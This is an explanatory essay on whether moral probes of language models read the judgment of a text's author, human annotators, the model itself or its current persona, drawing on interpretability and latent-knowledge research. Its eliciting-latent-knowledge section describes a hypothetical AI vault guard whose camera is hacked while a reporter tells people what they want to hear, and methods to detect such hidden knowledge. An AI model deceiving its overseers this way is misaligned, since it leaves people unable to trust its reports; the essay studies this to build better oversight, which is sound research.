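# Whose moral judgment does a probe of a language model recover?

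## What a moral probe is and whose judgment it might report

A moral probe is a small classifier that uses part of a language model's internal activity to classify an action as acceptable or wrong. (Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Its input is the numbers the model computed while processing the text, not the text itself. Researchers train it on examples labelled by people, or by another model standing in for people. Such probes do very well on plain cases. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, reached about 99% accuracy on uncontroversial actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick.

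So the model contains moral information. It is harder to say whose judgment that information represents, because predicting human writing well depends on several people's judgments at once, such as what most readers would condemn, what the writer of a post thinks of his own behaviour, and what the character now speaking would say. The model might also have an evaluation that deserves to count as its own. A probe could be detecting any of these judgments, which are nearly always the same on ordinary test items.

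### From text to a score

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of stages called layers. The running list, which every layer reads and adds to its values, is called the residual stream. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Kozlowski and colleagues mainly used, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers for each token.

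Information also travels between tokens. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and then processes each token's list separately. An instruction can therefore change the activations on a story's words only if it comes before the story; if it comes after, it can affect only activations further along. Researchers thus have to choose which token's activations to read. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), which studies how a record of past moral conduct affects a model's decisions, takes its candidate directions from the last token of that record and the last token before the model replies.

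Each list of activations can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, with each activation as one coordinate. Much research on these models assumes that properties of a text correspond to directions in that space. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the strength of a property is given by where a perpendicular from the point meets the line along that direction. Herrmann and Levinstein offer a toy version with two dimensions, in which true sentences form one cloud of points, false sentences form another, and an arrow runs between them. They warn that the arrow may track some other property that differs between the two sets of sentences. A moral direction is the same kind of arrow, with acceptable actions at one end and wrong ones at the other.

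A linear probe turns this picture into arithmetic:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight, and the constant b sets where the score crosses zero. Let a positive score mean "wrong" and a negative one "acceptable". The weights w, taken as an arrow, are the moral direction.

Researchers usually find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression passes the score through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), treats the result as the probability that the item is wrong, and adjusts w and b until those probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The difference of class means needs no adjusting at all. One averages the activations over the wrong items, averages them over the acceptable items, and subtracts:

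w = μ(wrong) − μ(acceptable)

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two methods on simple true and false statements. They point out that when the direction for a second property is not at right angles to the direction of interest, logistic regression can tilt its result to reduce the interference. The tilted direction is useful for sorting items but does not accurately locate the property. In the larger models they tried, both methods sorted statements about equally well.

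The difference appeared in steering, where a researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model is running and checks whether its output changes. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then steered LLaMA-2-13B as it processed false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured the effect on a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. A direction can thus be excellent for reading a property and still have little effect on the output when used for steering.

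### Four candidate judges

Suppose a man writes on an advice forum that he picked the plums off his neighbour's tree and made jam while the neighbour was away for three weeks. He says they would only have rotted, and he'd do it again. Most readers say he should have asked, and call it wrong. A chat model, made to choose between "acceptable" and "wrong" with no other instructions, picks "acceptable". But in the conversation at hand, somebody has told the model to answer as a stern headmaster who accepts no excuse for taking other people's things, and the headmaster's answer is "wrong".

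A probe might be reporting the evaluation of any of four judges: the text's author, the typical annotator who supplies the labels, the model itself, or its current persona.

A persona is the character whose words the model is producing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first phase, in which they learn to predict text. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona that answers unless someone asks for a different one. To map some of these characters, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, including editor and jester, computed a vector in activation space for each role, and compared the default Assistant's position with theirs.

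The author of a text is a separate case, because the model can represent an author without playing one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent what Linda wants, what David wants, and what the story's implicit author intends. The plum-picker's approval of himself is the same kind of information, because it helps the model predict his next sentence regardless of what anyone else thinks of him.

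Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, distinguish between evaluative and descriptive representations. An evaluative representation captures how favourable a thing is to the model in its current context, such as how good ice cream is, while a descriptive one captures some other property, such as how cold it is. "Most people condemn this" is descriptive because it is a fact about people, and a model could represent it perfectly while still choosing what people condemn.

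Two posts are enough to tell four judges apart, but one is not, because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose the second post is from a woman who told her grandmother that she loved a hand-knitted scarf and now feels sick about lying.

| Judge | The plums | The scarf |
|---|---|---|
| The text's author | acceptable | wrong |
| The typical annotator | wrong | acceptable |
| The model, as the default Assistant | acceptable | acceptable |
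| The current persona (the headmaster) | wrong | wrong |

Each row has a different pattern, so a probe that called the plums wrong and the scarf acceptable would match only the annotators. Disagreement items are those on which the candidate judges give different verdicts. A real experiment needs many of them, because a probe can get any single item wrong for reasons unrelated to the judges.

### Why ordinary training data cannot separate the judges

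Moral datasets contain few items that people disagree about, because their makers wanted clean labels. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. For everyday morality, they also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They took longer items from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They included only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement among voters.

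These filters are sensible for testing whether a model knows basic morality, but they also remove most of the cases where the judges would disagree. If 95% of readers condemn an act, the default Assistant very probably condemns it too, and so does almost any persona that isn't a villain.

The author is a partial exception. A Reddit narrator whom nearly everybody condemns may still think he did nothing wrong, so the long posts probably contain some disagreement between author and readers. Because the label always comes from the readers, fitting those posts pushes a probe away from the author's view. The labels don't separate the annotators' judgment from the model's in the same way. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) found that models often agree with the majority label on a set of 500 items derived from ETHICS, while the reasons they give put different weight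 on harm, respect, promise-keeping and the like. Two sources of judgment can therefore produce the same labels for different reasons, and the probe's training uses only the labels.

"The typical annotator" also represents a particular group. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India matched the everyday-morality labels 93.9% of the time. The dataset also includes about a thousand contentious posts on which Reddit voters split, but these are less useful here than they look because a split vote gives no typical verdict to compare with the model's.

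The same problem arose earlier in research on truth, where Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". The direction a moral probe finds may also not be specifically moral. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judgments of good against bad and of true against false fall along nearly the same line in activation space, which it calls the Valence-Assent Axis. A probe that separates acceptable from wrong might then be detecting something like plain agreement, and it would still be unclear whose agreement that is.

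### A two-number example

An invented example shows how a probe can end up reporting one judge's verdicts when its training data favour neither judge. Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, and encodes people's disapproval three times as strongly as its own. The first activation is 3 when people disapprove of an item and −3 when they don't. The second is 1 when the model disapproves and −1 when it doesn't. In the training data people and the model always agree, so every wrong item sits at (3, 1) and every acceptable item at (−3, −1).

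The difference of the class means is (6, 2), which points along (3, 1). With w = (3, 1) and b = 0, the probe gives wrong items a score of 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 and acceptable items −10, so it classifies them all correctly. Suppose there is also an item at (3, −1) that people condemn and the model does not. Its score is 9 − 1 = 8, so the probe labels it wrong, as people do.

If the strengths are swapped, so that people's disapproval has strength 1 and the model's has strength 3, the probe still fits the training data perfectly, but its direction is now (1, 3). The same kind of item is at (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it as acceptable, as the model does.

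Training accuracy does not distinguish these two probes. In general, if the model encodes people's disapproval with strength p and its own with strength m, the disputed item scores p² − m², so the probe's verdict on that item follows whichever disapproval is encoded more strongly. That depends on the model's geometry and not on the labels, even though people wrote them.

The choice of fitting method can also matter, and two researchers with identical data could reach opposite answers about whose judgment they had found. Suppose the strengths are again 3 and 1, but the first number has a noise variance of 36 and the second has a variance of 1. The class means stay the same, so their difference is still (3, 1) and still agrees with people. But Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression in effect divides each coordinate of this difference by its variance when the noise is bell-shaped,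 the same in both classes, and unrelated between the two numbers. That gives (3/36, 1), or about (0.08, 1). The disputed item at (3, −1) then scores 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which agrees with the model instead.

Steering alone does not show whose judgment a direction tracks. Suppose the model's choices depend only on the second number. Adding (6, 2) to an acceptable item moves it from (−3, −1) to (3, 1), which flips the sign of both numbers and so changes the model's behaviour. The experimenter would see that the direction controls the model's choices, but on disputed items it would still track what people think.

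### Three senses of "own evaluation"

The model is the least well defined of the four judges. In this literature, "the model's own evaluation" refers to at least three different things, which need not occur together.

One candidate for the model's own judgment is whatever the default Assistant chooses. A model's forced-choice position is the answer it picks when it is given two answers and no persona and has to choose. This position is easy to measure, and measuring it requires no claim about an inner life. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) define a model's position this way in *Advising or Convincing?* and say outright that they do not mean a belief. But the Assistant is itself a persona, so somebody who suspects that it is only a role will not accept its answers as the model's own.

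That suspicion leads to a more demanding sense, on which the model's own evaluation is whatever stays fixed while the personas change. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar standard for beliefs, listing uniformity with accuracy, coherence and use as their four standards for a belief-like representation. It is an open question whether a language model has any such fixed evaluation, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a range of views. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, an alien agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system, which runs characters but has no goals of its own. A "router" falls between the two. It is a simple mechanism that selects which character to run and may serve some goal in doing so. If the operating-system view is right, a search for the fixed evaluation will find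 nothing, because every evaluation belongs to some character.

The evidence so far is limited and mixed. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences beneath the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it avoids, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. The message stops just before the result. When asked to continue it, the model assigned 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Before post-training, the model typically gave about even odds. So preferences that training gave to the Assistant can affect text in another voice. This doesn't show that an evaluation holds across all personas, and Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much.

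In the remaining, causal sense, the model's own evaluation is whatever representation drives its choices, and the test is steering. This corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, which requires the model to draw on an internal tag when computing its output. Some methods use this test to select a direction. *Echoes of Deeds*, for example, chooses among its candidate moral directions by steering with each one. There is better evidence that a direction chosen this way drives behaviour than there is for one chosen to sort labelled examples, though the two-number example shows how it could still report somebody else's opinion on disputed items.

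In practice, a probe can meet the first of these senses and fail the last. In Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues used a probe to predict the default Assistant's preferences between tasks, with a correlation of about 0.94 on tasks the probe had not seen. Yet pushing along the probe's direction did not swing the model's choices as it had in a smaller model. Pradhan and colleagues could read a model's position in every kind of request they tried, but steering along that direction changed the replies in only some of them.

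Philosophers have started to ask what an evaluation would belong to if a language model had one. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates: the model as a whole, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the persona. They take seriously the idea that personas help to distinguish whatever minds there are from one another. Somebody who holds that view has little reason to look for an evaluation beneath the personas, since whatever the Assistant or the headmaster favours would be that persona's own evaluation.

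### Holding the probe fixed

The training data cannot show whose judgment the probe reports, so researchers have to test this after training. They train the probe once, usually on uncontroversial items with no persona in the prompt, and then keep w and b fixed. Any later change in the score has to come from the activations.

Marks and Tegmark used disagreement items in this way to distinguish a simpler pair of properties, "true" and "likely to appear in text". The two go together in plain statements about cities but often conflict in negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model they tested rates "France" as the most likely next country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, while probes trained on truth mostly stayed accurate in the larger models. So the truth probes were detecting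 more than likelihood. A moral version of this test would use a set of items like the plums.

The other approach keeps the item the same and changes what surrounds it. A researcher might attribute an opinion to a fictional character called Alice or, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, tell the model to respond as a liberal or as a conservative. A prompt-conditioned shift is the resulting change in the fixed probe's output for the same item, and its size is informative. In the two-number example, suppose a persona prompt flips the sign of the second number but not the first. On an item that everyone used to condemn, the probe that mostly weighs people's disapproval, w = (3, 1), drops from 10 to 8 and keeps its verdict. The probe with w = (1, 3) drops from 10 to −8, which reverses its verdict.

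Real results will be less clear. An instruction to answer as a conservative may change the character the model is playing, but it may also change which public the model treats as relevant, in which case the reading from a probe for "what people think" would change too. A reading that doesn't change is no easier to interpret. The probe could be tracking annotators' opinions, which don't depend on the model's role, or an evaluation of the model's own that persists across personas. Distinguishing between these explanations requires items on which the annotators and the model disagree.

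## Probes that learned a fictional character's opinion

Researchers working on factual questions were the first who had to separate a model's own judgment from its predictions of other people's judgments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and the system carries out the actions it predicts will lead to pictures that people like. Swapping the diamond for a fake or hacking the camera can also produce a perfect picture. In those cases the predictor must contain the information that something is wrong, since it could not otherwise have predicted the picture so well. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such information out of a model when people cannot check it themselves.

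### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the answers for easy cases, where they can see everything that happens. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

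The direct translator converts the predictor's record of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and answers based on its position. The human simulator uses the predictor's state only to predict what the camera will show, and then predicts what a person would conclude from those pictures. In the easy cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. When somebody has hacked the camera, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

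Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set that worry aside, which is harder to do with moral labels. Those labels are people's verdicts, so a reporter that predicts the verdicts perfectly is always scored as correct. A moral probe that reports the typical annotator's verdict is a human simulator in this sense, and one that reports the model's own evaluation would be a kind of direct translator.

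In early 2022 the non-profit behind the report offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One family of proposals considered two situations that look identical on camera, but the diamond is still there in only one of them. The simulator must give the same answer in both, while the translator can give different answers, so the idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The organisers' counterexample was a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the picture. Its answers vary, but they don't depend on where the diamond is. The organisers also had counterexamples to the other main families.

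### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed a way to train probes without human labels. Such a probe is not directly trained to copy people's mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false. It looks for a direction in activation space that assigns the two opposite truth values.

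The method starts from a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a whale a fish?" The researcher makes two texts from each question, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", which together are called a contrast pair. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations at one layer.

The two halves of a pair differ most obviously in their last word, which is of no interest. A normalisation step therefore takes the activations for all the "Yes" texts, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, then does the same separately for the "No" texts. After this, the two groups no longer differ on average.

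The probe has the same form as the logistic regression described earlier, so p(x) is a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts it to make the sum of two terms as small as possible over all the questions:

consistency term = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence term = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term requires one of the two to be close to zero. For the whale question, probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No" give a total of 0 + 0.01. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81. These terms don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was right more than half the time.

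The method was about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly, on average across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when a prompt led the model to give wrong answers. These results made it look like a candidate for the direct translator.

### Any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logic does much less work than it seems to. Their first theorem concerns any rule h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1. The rule might be "the answer is yes", but it might just as well be "the question mentions an animal". Take the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then:

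consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is 0. Neither term can be negative, so this probe has the best possible score. The probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is h. Every yes-or-no property of the questions therefore has a probe that scores as well as a perfect truth detector.

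Their second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. One can take any trained probe and, for any questions one likes, replace p with 1 − p on both halves of the pair. This reverses the probe's answers to those questions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the score does not change, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 1 in the same way as probabilities near 0. (The original term did not, and they corrected it.)

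Farquhar and colleagues point out that these proofs show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the probe's random starting values. The natural guess is that it finds whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran tests to see what training found.

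### Banana, Shed and Alice

They took film reviews from IMDb and asked whether each was positive or negative, so one half of each contrast pair ended in "positive" and the other in "negative". The main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and had only been pre-trained. They added the word "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" to the end of the rest.

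With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods all classified the reviews well. One of the simpler methods takes the direction along which the pairs' differences vary most (principal component analysis), and the other sorts the pairs into two clusters. With the extra words, all three methods fell to chance (50% accuracy) on the reviews, and the simpler methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 contrast-consistent probes that differed only in their random starting values, and many distinguished Banana from Shed with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels still worked, so the information about the reviews was still there.

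The probe in the theorem detects a combination, giving a high probability when "positive" goes with "Shed" or "negative" goes with "Banana". A probe that detected only "Banana" would do badly on consistency, because the word is the same in both halves of a pair and both would get the same probability. Normalisation removes the average effect of "positive" and "negative" but leaves such combinations alone. The right answer is also a combination, of "positive" with a favourable review or "negative" with an unfavourable one, so it is hard to see how more normalisation could remove the combinations involving "Banana" and "Shed" without removing this one too.

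In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced "Banana" with something more common in real text, a person's opinion. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt then gave a review, said that Alice thought it positive or negative (chosen at random), and ended with a speaker's own view. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive or negative. In Chinchilla, one mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed about five mentions before the effect was clear.

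Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about what the probe learned here. It may track Alice's opinion, or it may track no opinion and only detect whether the "positive" or "negative" in the sentence about Alice matches the one at the end of the prompt. It could also track the opinion of the speaker at the end, because if everyone copies Alice, a model that predicts text well should expect the speaker to copy her too.

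Another experiment avoided the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options, and half the texts were about companies. Each prompt began with three worked examples answered by Alice. In the altered version, she deliberately got the two company examples wrong, and the prompt included an explanation that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company". The prompt did not include her answer for the final text.

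Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, while the rest gave the right one. The probes did well on other topics. All of them had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values, so whose verdict a probe gave depended on chance alone, whereas it depended on the fitting method in the previous section's two-number example.

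The result did not hold for every method or model. The two simpler methods stayed accurate on company texts, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for Alice's answer and the correct one. The instruction-trained T5 model showed no such effect. "Opinion" also overstates what the probes picked up. The prompt describes Alice as deliberately giving wrong answers, so a probe that agreed with her was predicting what she would say, not what she believes.

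Even natural changes to a prompt affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal and careful answers, whether or not it attributed them to a fictional Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, even though principal component analysis doesn't use the consistency rule. The methods' results seem to depend mostly on the contrast pairs.

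In all these experiments the researchers trained a new probe for each version of the prompt. The results therefore show which feature a method picks out when several are available. They don't count as prompt-conditioned shifts, because those require using the same probe for every version of the prompt.

### Are there only a few candidates?

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism in December 2022. He granted that his method might find "what a human would say" instead of what a model believes, and that his experiments had not shown that anyone could tell the two apart. But he expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. He reasoned that it might help a model to work out whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but rarely whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt mentioned him. Burns expected between two and eight such features,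 and he thought that even a thousand would be manageable.

Researchers could then list the candidate features and use hard questions to choose among them. Suppose a future model knows the answer to a question that no human can answer. The feature for "what people would say" should give a probability near 50%, because people don't know, while the feature for what the model believes should give a confident yes or no.

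Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and a great many famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and the model has room to represent many features at once. Another objection is that people are often confident when they are wrong, so "what people would say" need not be near 50% on hard questions. Burns could answer this by choosing questions on which people have no opinion. A harder objection to answer is that a simulated character need not be human. A model able to answer questions beyond human ability could also simulate a character with that ability, whose answers would be just as confident as the model's own.

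A more radical objection is that a model like Chinchilla may have no beliefs of its own. Pre-training teaches it to predict what people write, so it may contain only simulated people. Burns himself guessed that 2022 models represented roughly what a person would call true, and nothing beyond that.

The best reply is that facts affect stories even when no character knows them. Suppose a truck tows two sisters' car while they are at lunch. As they walk back, both believe the car is where they left it, but the next sentence will probably have them staring at an empty space. To predict that sentence, a model needs some representation of the car's location that differs from what either sister believes. This is a reason to expect something like a truth feature even in a model trained only to predict text, though the feature may still be hard to find.

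*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, reports a newer algorithm for elicitation without human labels. It looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The algorithm did about as well as training on human labels for TruthfulQA, for checking mathematical solutions and for judging how helpful a reply is. TruthfulQA is the most interesting of the three here because many people get its questions wrong.

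### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a more controlled test. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers based on whether it is in the eastern one, so he puts Sydney in the north. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Training eight original models on 12 such tasks each gave 96 "quirky" models.

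A quirky model answers the same question differently depending on whether the prompt contains Alice's name or Bob's, and Mallen and colleagues knew both answers. They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, then applied them unchanged to prompts with Bob's. They point out that two kinds of probe fit the training data equally well, one that predicts the correct answer and one that predicts what the model is about to say. These probes give different answers only on prompts with Bob's name.

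The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random true item than to a random false one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To see how much of the correct answer was recoverable, Mallen and colleagues compared each probe with a floor (a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts) and a ceiling (a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's):

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

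The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

| Method, trained on Alice's easy questions unless stated | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
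|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of class means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

Contrast-consistent search was designed to work without labels so that it could train on questions nobody can label. The last row is a bad sign for that purpose, because adding such questions made the method much worse. However, its probes rarely switched to Bob's answer when the name changed.

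The answer a probe recovered also depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly recovered the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes recovered the model's upcoming output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose performance above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. Two researchers who probed the same quirky model at different layers could disagree about whether they had found the truth or Bob's answer.

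This is good evidence that a model can represent an answer that doesn't depend on the character it is speaking for, and that a fixed probe can read it. It is weaker evidence about whose answer that is. A well-informed person would also give the correct answers to these questions, so although the experiment distinguishes the truth from Bob's answers, it can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's wrong answers and moved them to Alice's prompts. Those probes did not follow the model's output either, so stability across characters doesn't show that a probe tracks the truth. Most of the experiments also introduced Bob with only slight changes to the models' weights. In the models that Mallen and colleagues compared, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% with more thorough retraining.

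Quirky models are still in use, including as one of the benchmarks in *MechELK* (2026), a framework for eliciting latent knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the probing results but instead trains an extra persona inside the model to report what the model knows. Anyone using that method for moral questions would have to ask whether the verdict was the model's or the extra persona's.

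### When politics is easier to find than truth

Bob's rules and "Banana" were both artificial. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods against features that cause trouble in practice. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, used Llama 3.1 models that had only been pre-trained. They tested methods that use no labels, as well as a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, which they hoped would carry over to harder subjects.

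One test was based on the Alice experiment. Each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and in the prompt, a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two.

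Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were unrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. Nearly all the methods still matched leaning better when the prompt was about accuracy. The exception was a method that combines many directions found by principal component analysis. Results were similar for comments from a news site, where most methods picked up toxicity whether or not the prompt was about it.

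In the test closest to morality, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, some typically liberal and some typically conservative. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and scores in between for the political claims. They measured what share of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. A method that was equally confident on both kinds of item would get 50%. None of the methods they tested reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

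*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their shorter account, describes a method that has the model label some items, puts those labels into the next prompt as examples, and repeats. On the political claims, the method ended up marking every liberal answer correct. It reads the model's output rather than its activations, so it isn't a probe, but it has the same weakness of settling on a consistent set of answers without checking whose answers they are.

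### From truth to morality

The theorem about contrast-consistent search also applies to moral questions. "Most readers condemn this", "the author approves of this" and "the headmaster would forbid this" each assign every item a 0 or a 1, so each has a probe with a perfect score. Requiring more logical consistency would not help much, because the headmaster's judgments can be consistent too. The lesson about prominent features also applies. If a prompt mentions what somebody thinks of an action, a method that looks for the most prominent moral feature may well find that person's opinion.

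The fixed-probe design of the quirky-model experiments also carries over to moral judgments, but their scoring does not, because it needs an answer key. If Alice and Bob disagree about a sum, we can check the arithmetic and mark a probe wrong when it gives Bob's answer. There is no such key for a disagreement between a liberal and a conservative about assisted dying. Researchers usually use the majority of annotators as the key, which makes "correct" mean "what the typical annotator says" by definition. Christiano and colleagues chose their example to avoid this problem, since they wanted facts about the outside world that are not "philosophically fraught", such as whether the diamond is still there.

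The story of the towed car has no clear moral counterpart either. A character who falsely believes the car is still there will find an empty parking space, and the narrator has to mention it. A false moral belief, if such things exist, doesn't have to lead to anything a narrator would mention. Other characters may object, but then the model only has to predict those characters. So there is less reason to expect pre-training to produce a verdict separate from everyone's opinions on moral questions than on factual ones.

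Burns's hard questions have a rough counterpart in questions that divide people, where a feature for average opinion should give a middling reading and a judge with a definite view should give a confident one. The method that marked every liberal answer correct was confident on such questions, but its confidence could come from the model's own leaning or from the views of one large group of writers. Canavan and colleagues count this result as a failure because they wanted the political claims to score in the middle. It is fair to ask that of a truth detector, but it would be odd to ask it of a moral probe, since a model with moral evaluations of its own would have no reason to put them at the midpoint.

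## Moral directions fitted to human ratings

On the simplest account, a moral probe is a human simulator, which predicts how a typical annotator would judge an act. A high score for "wrong" would then mean that most raters would condemn the act, whether or not that matches the model's own judgment.

### What the labels record

Annotators sometimes predict other people's judgments instead of giving their own moral views. In the well-being part of ETHICS, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for "a typical person from the US". In the part on justice, they judged whether an everyday person might reasonably make a certain claim. The labels for the short everyday scenarios were made differently. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which he doesn't. The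 writer's intention set the label, and other workers then checked it.

Psychologists' vignettes provide another kind of human rating, which identifies the kind of moral concern a story raises rather than how bad the act is. Moral Foundations Theory sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, are short scenarios that each illustrate one concern, and their ratings include the share of respondents who matched a scenario to the intended concern. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used the five best-matched vignettes for each concern to check results from another dataset.

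### Early moral directions

The first moral direction in a modern language model came from BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" They averaged the activations for each verb over several wordings and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the verbs differed most. They then scored any new phrase by its position along this direction, rescaling the scores so that "killing people" came out at −1.

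Human judgment entered this calculation through the choice of verbs, not through ratings. The researchers picked verbs that earlier work had placed at the good end, the bad end or in between. When they drew verbs at random instead, the main direction captured 15% of the variation on average, compared with 26% before, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's answers or not at all.

Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students and later to 234 crowd workers from various countries. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the crowd workers' at 0.79. The researchers described the scores as the biases of the unknown people who had written BERT's training text, not as BERT's own moral view. This is close to the annotator view, with writers in place of raters.

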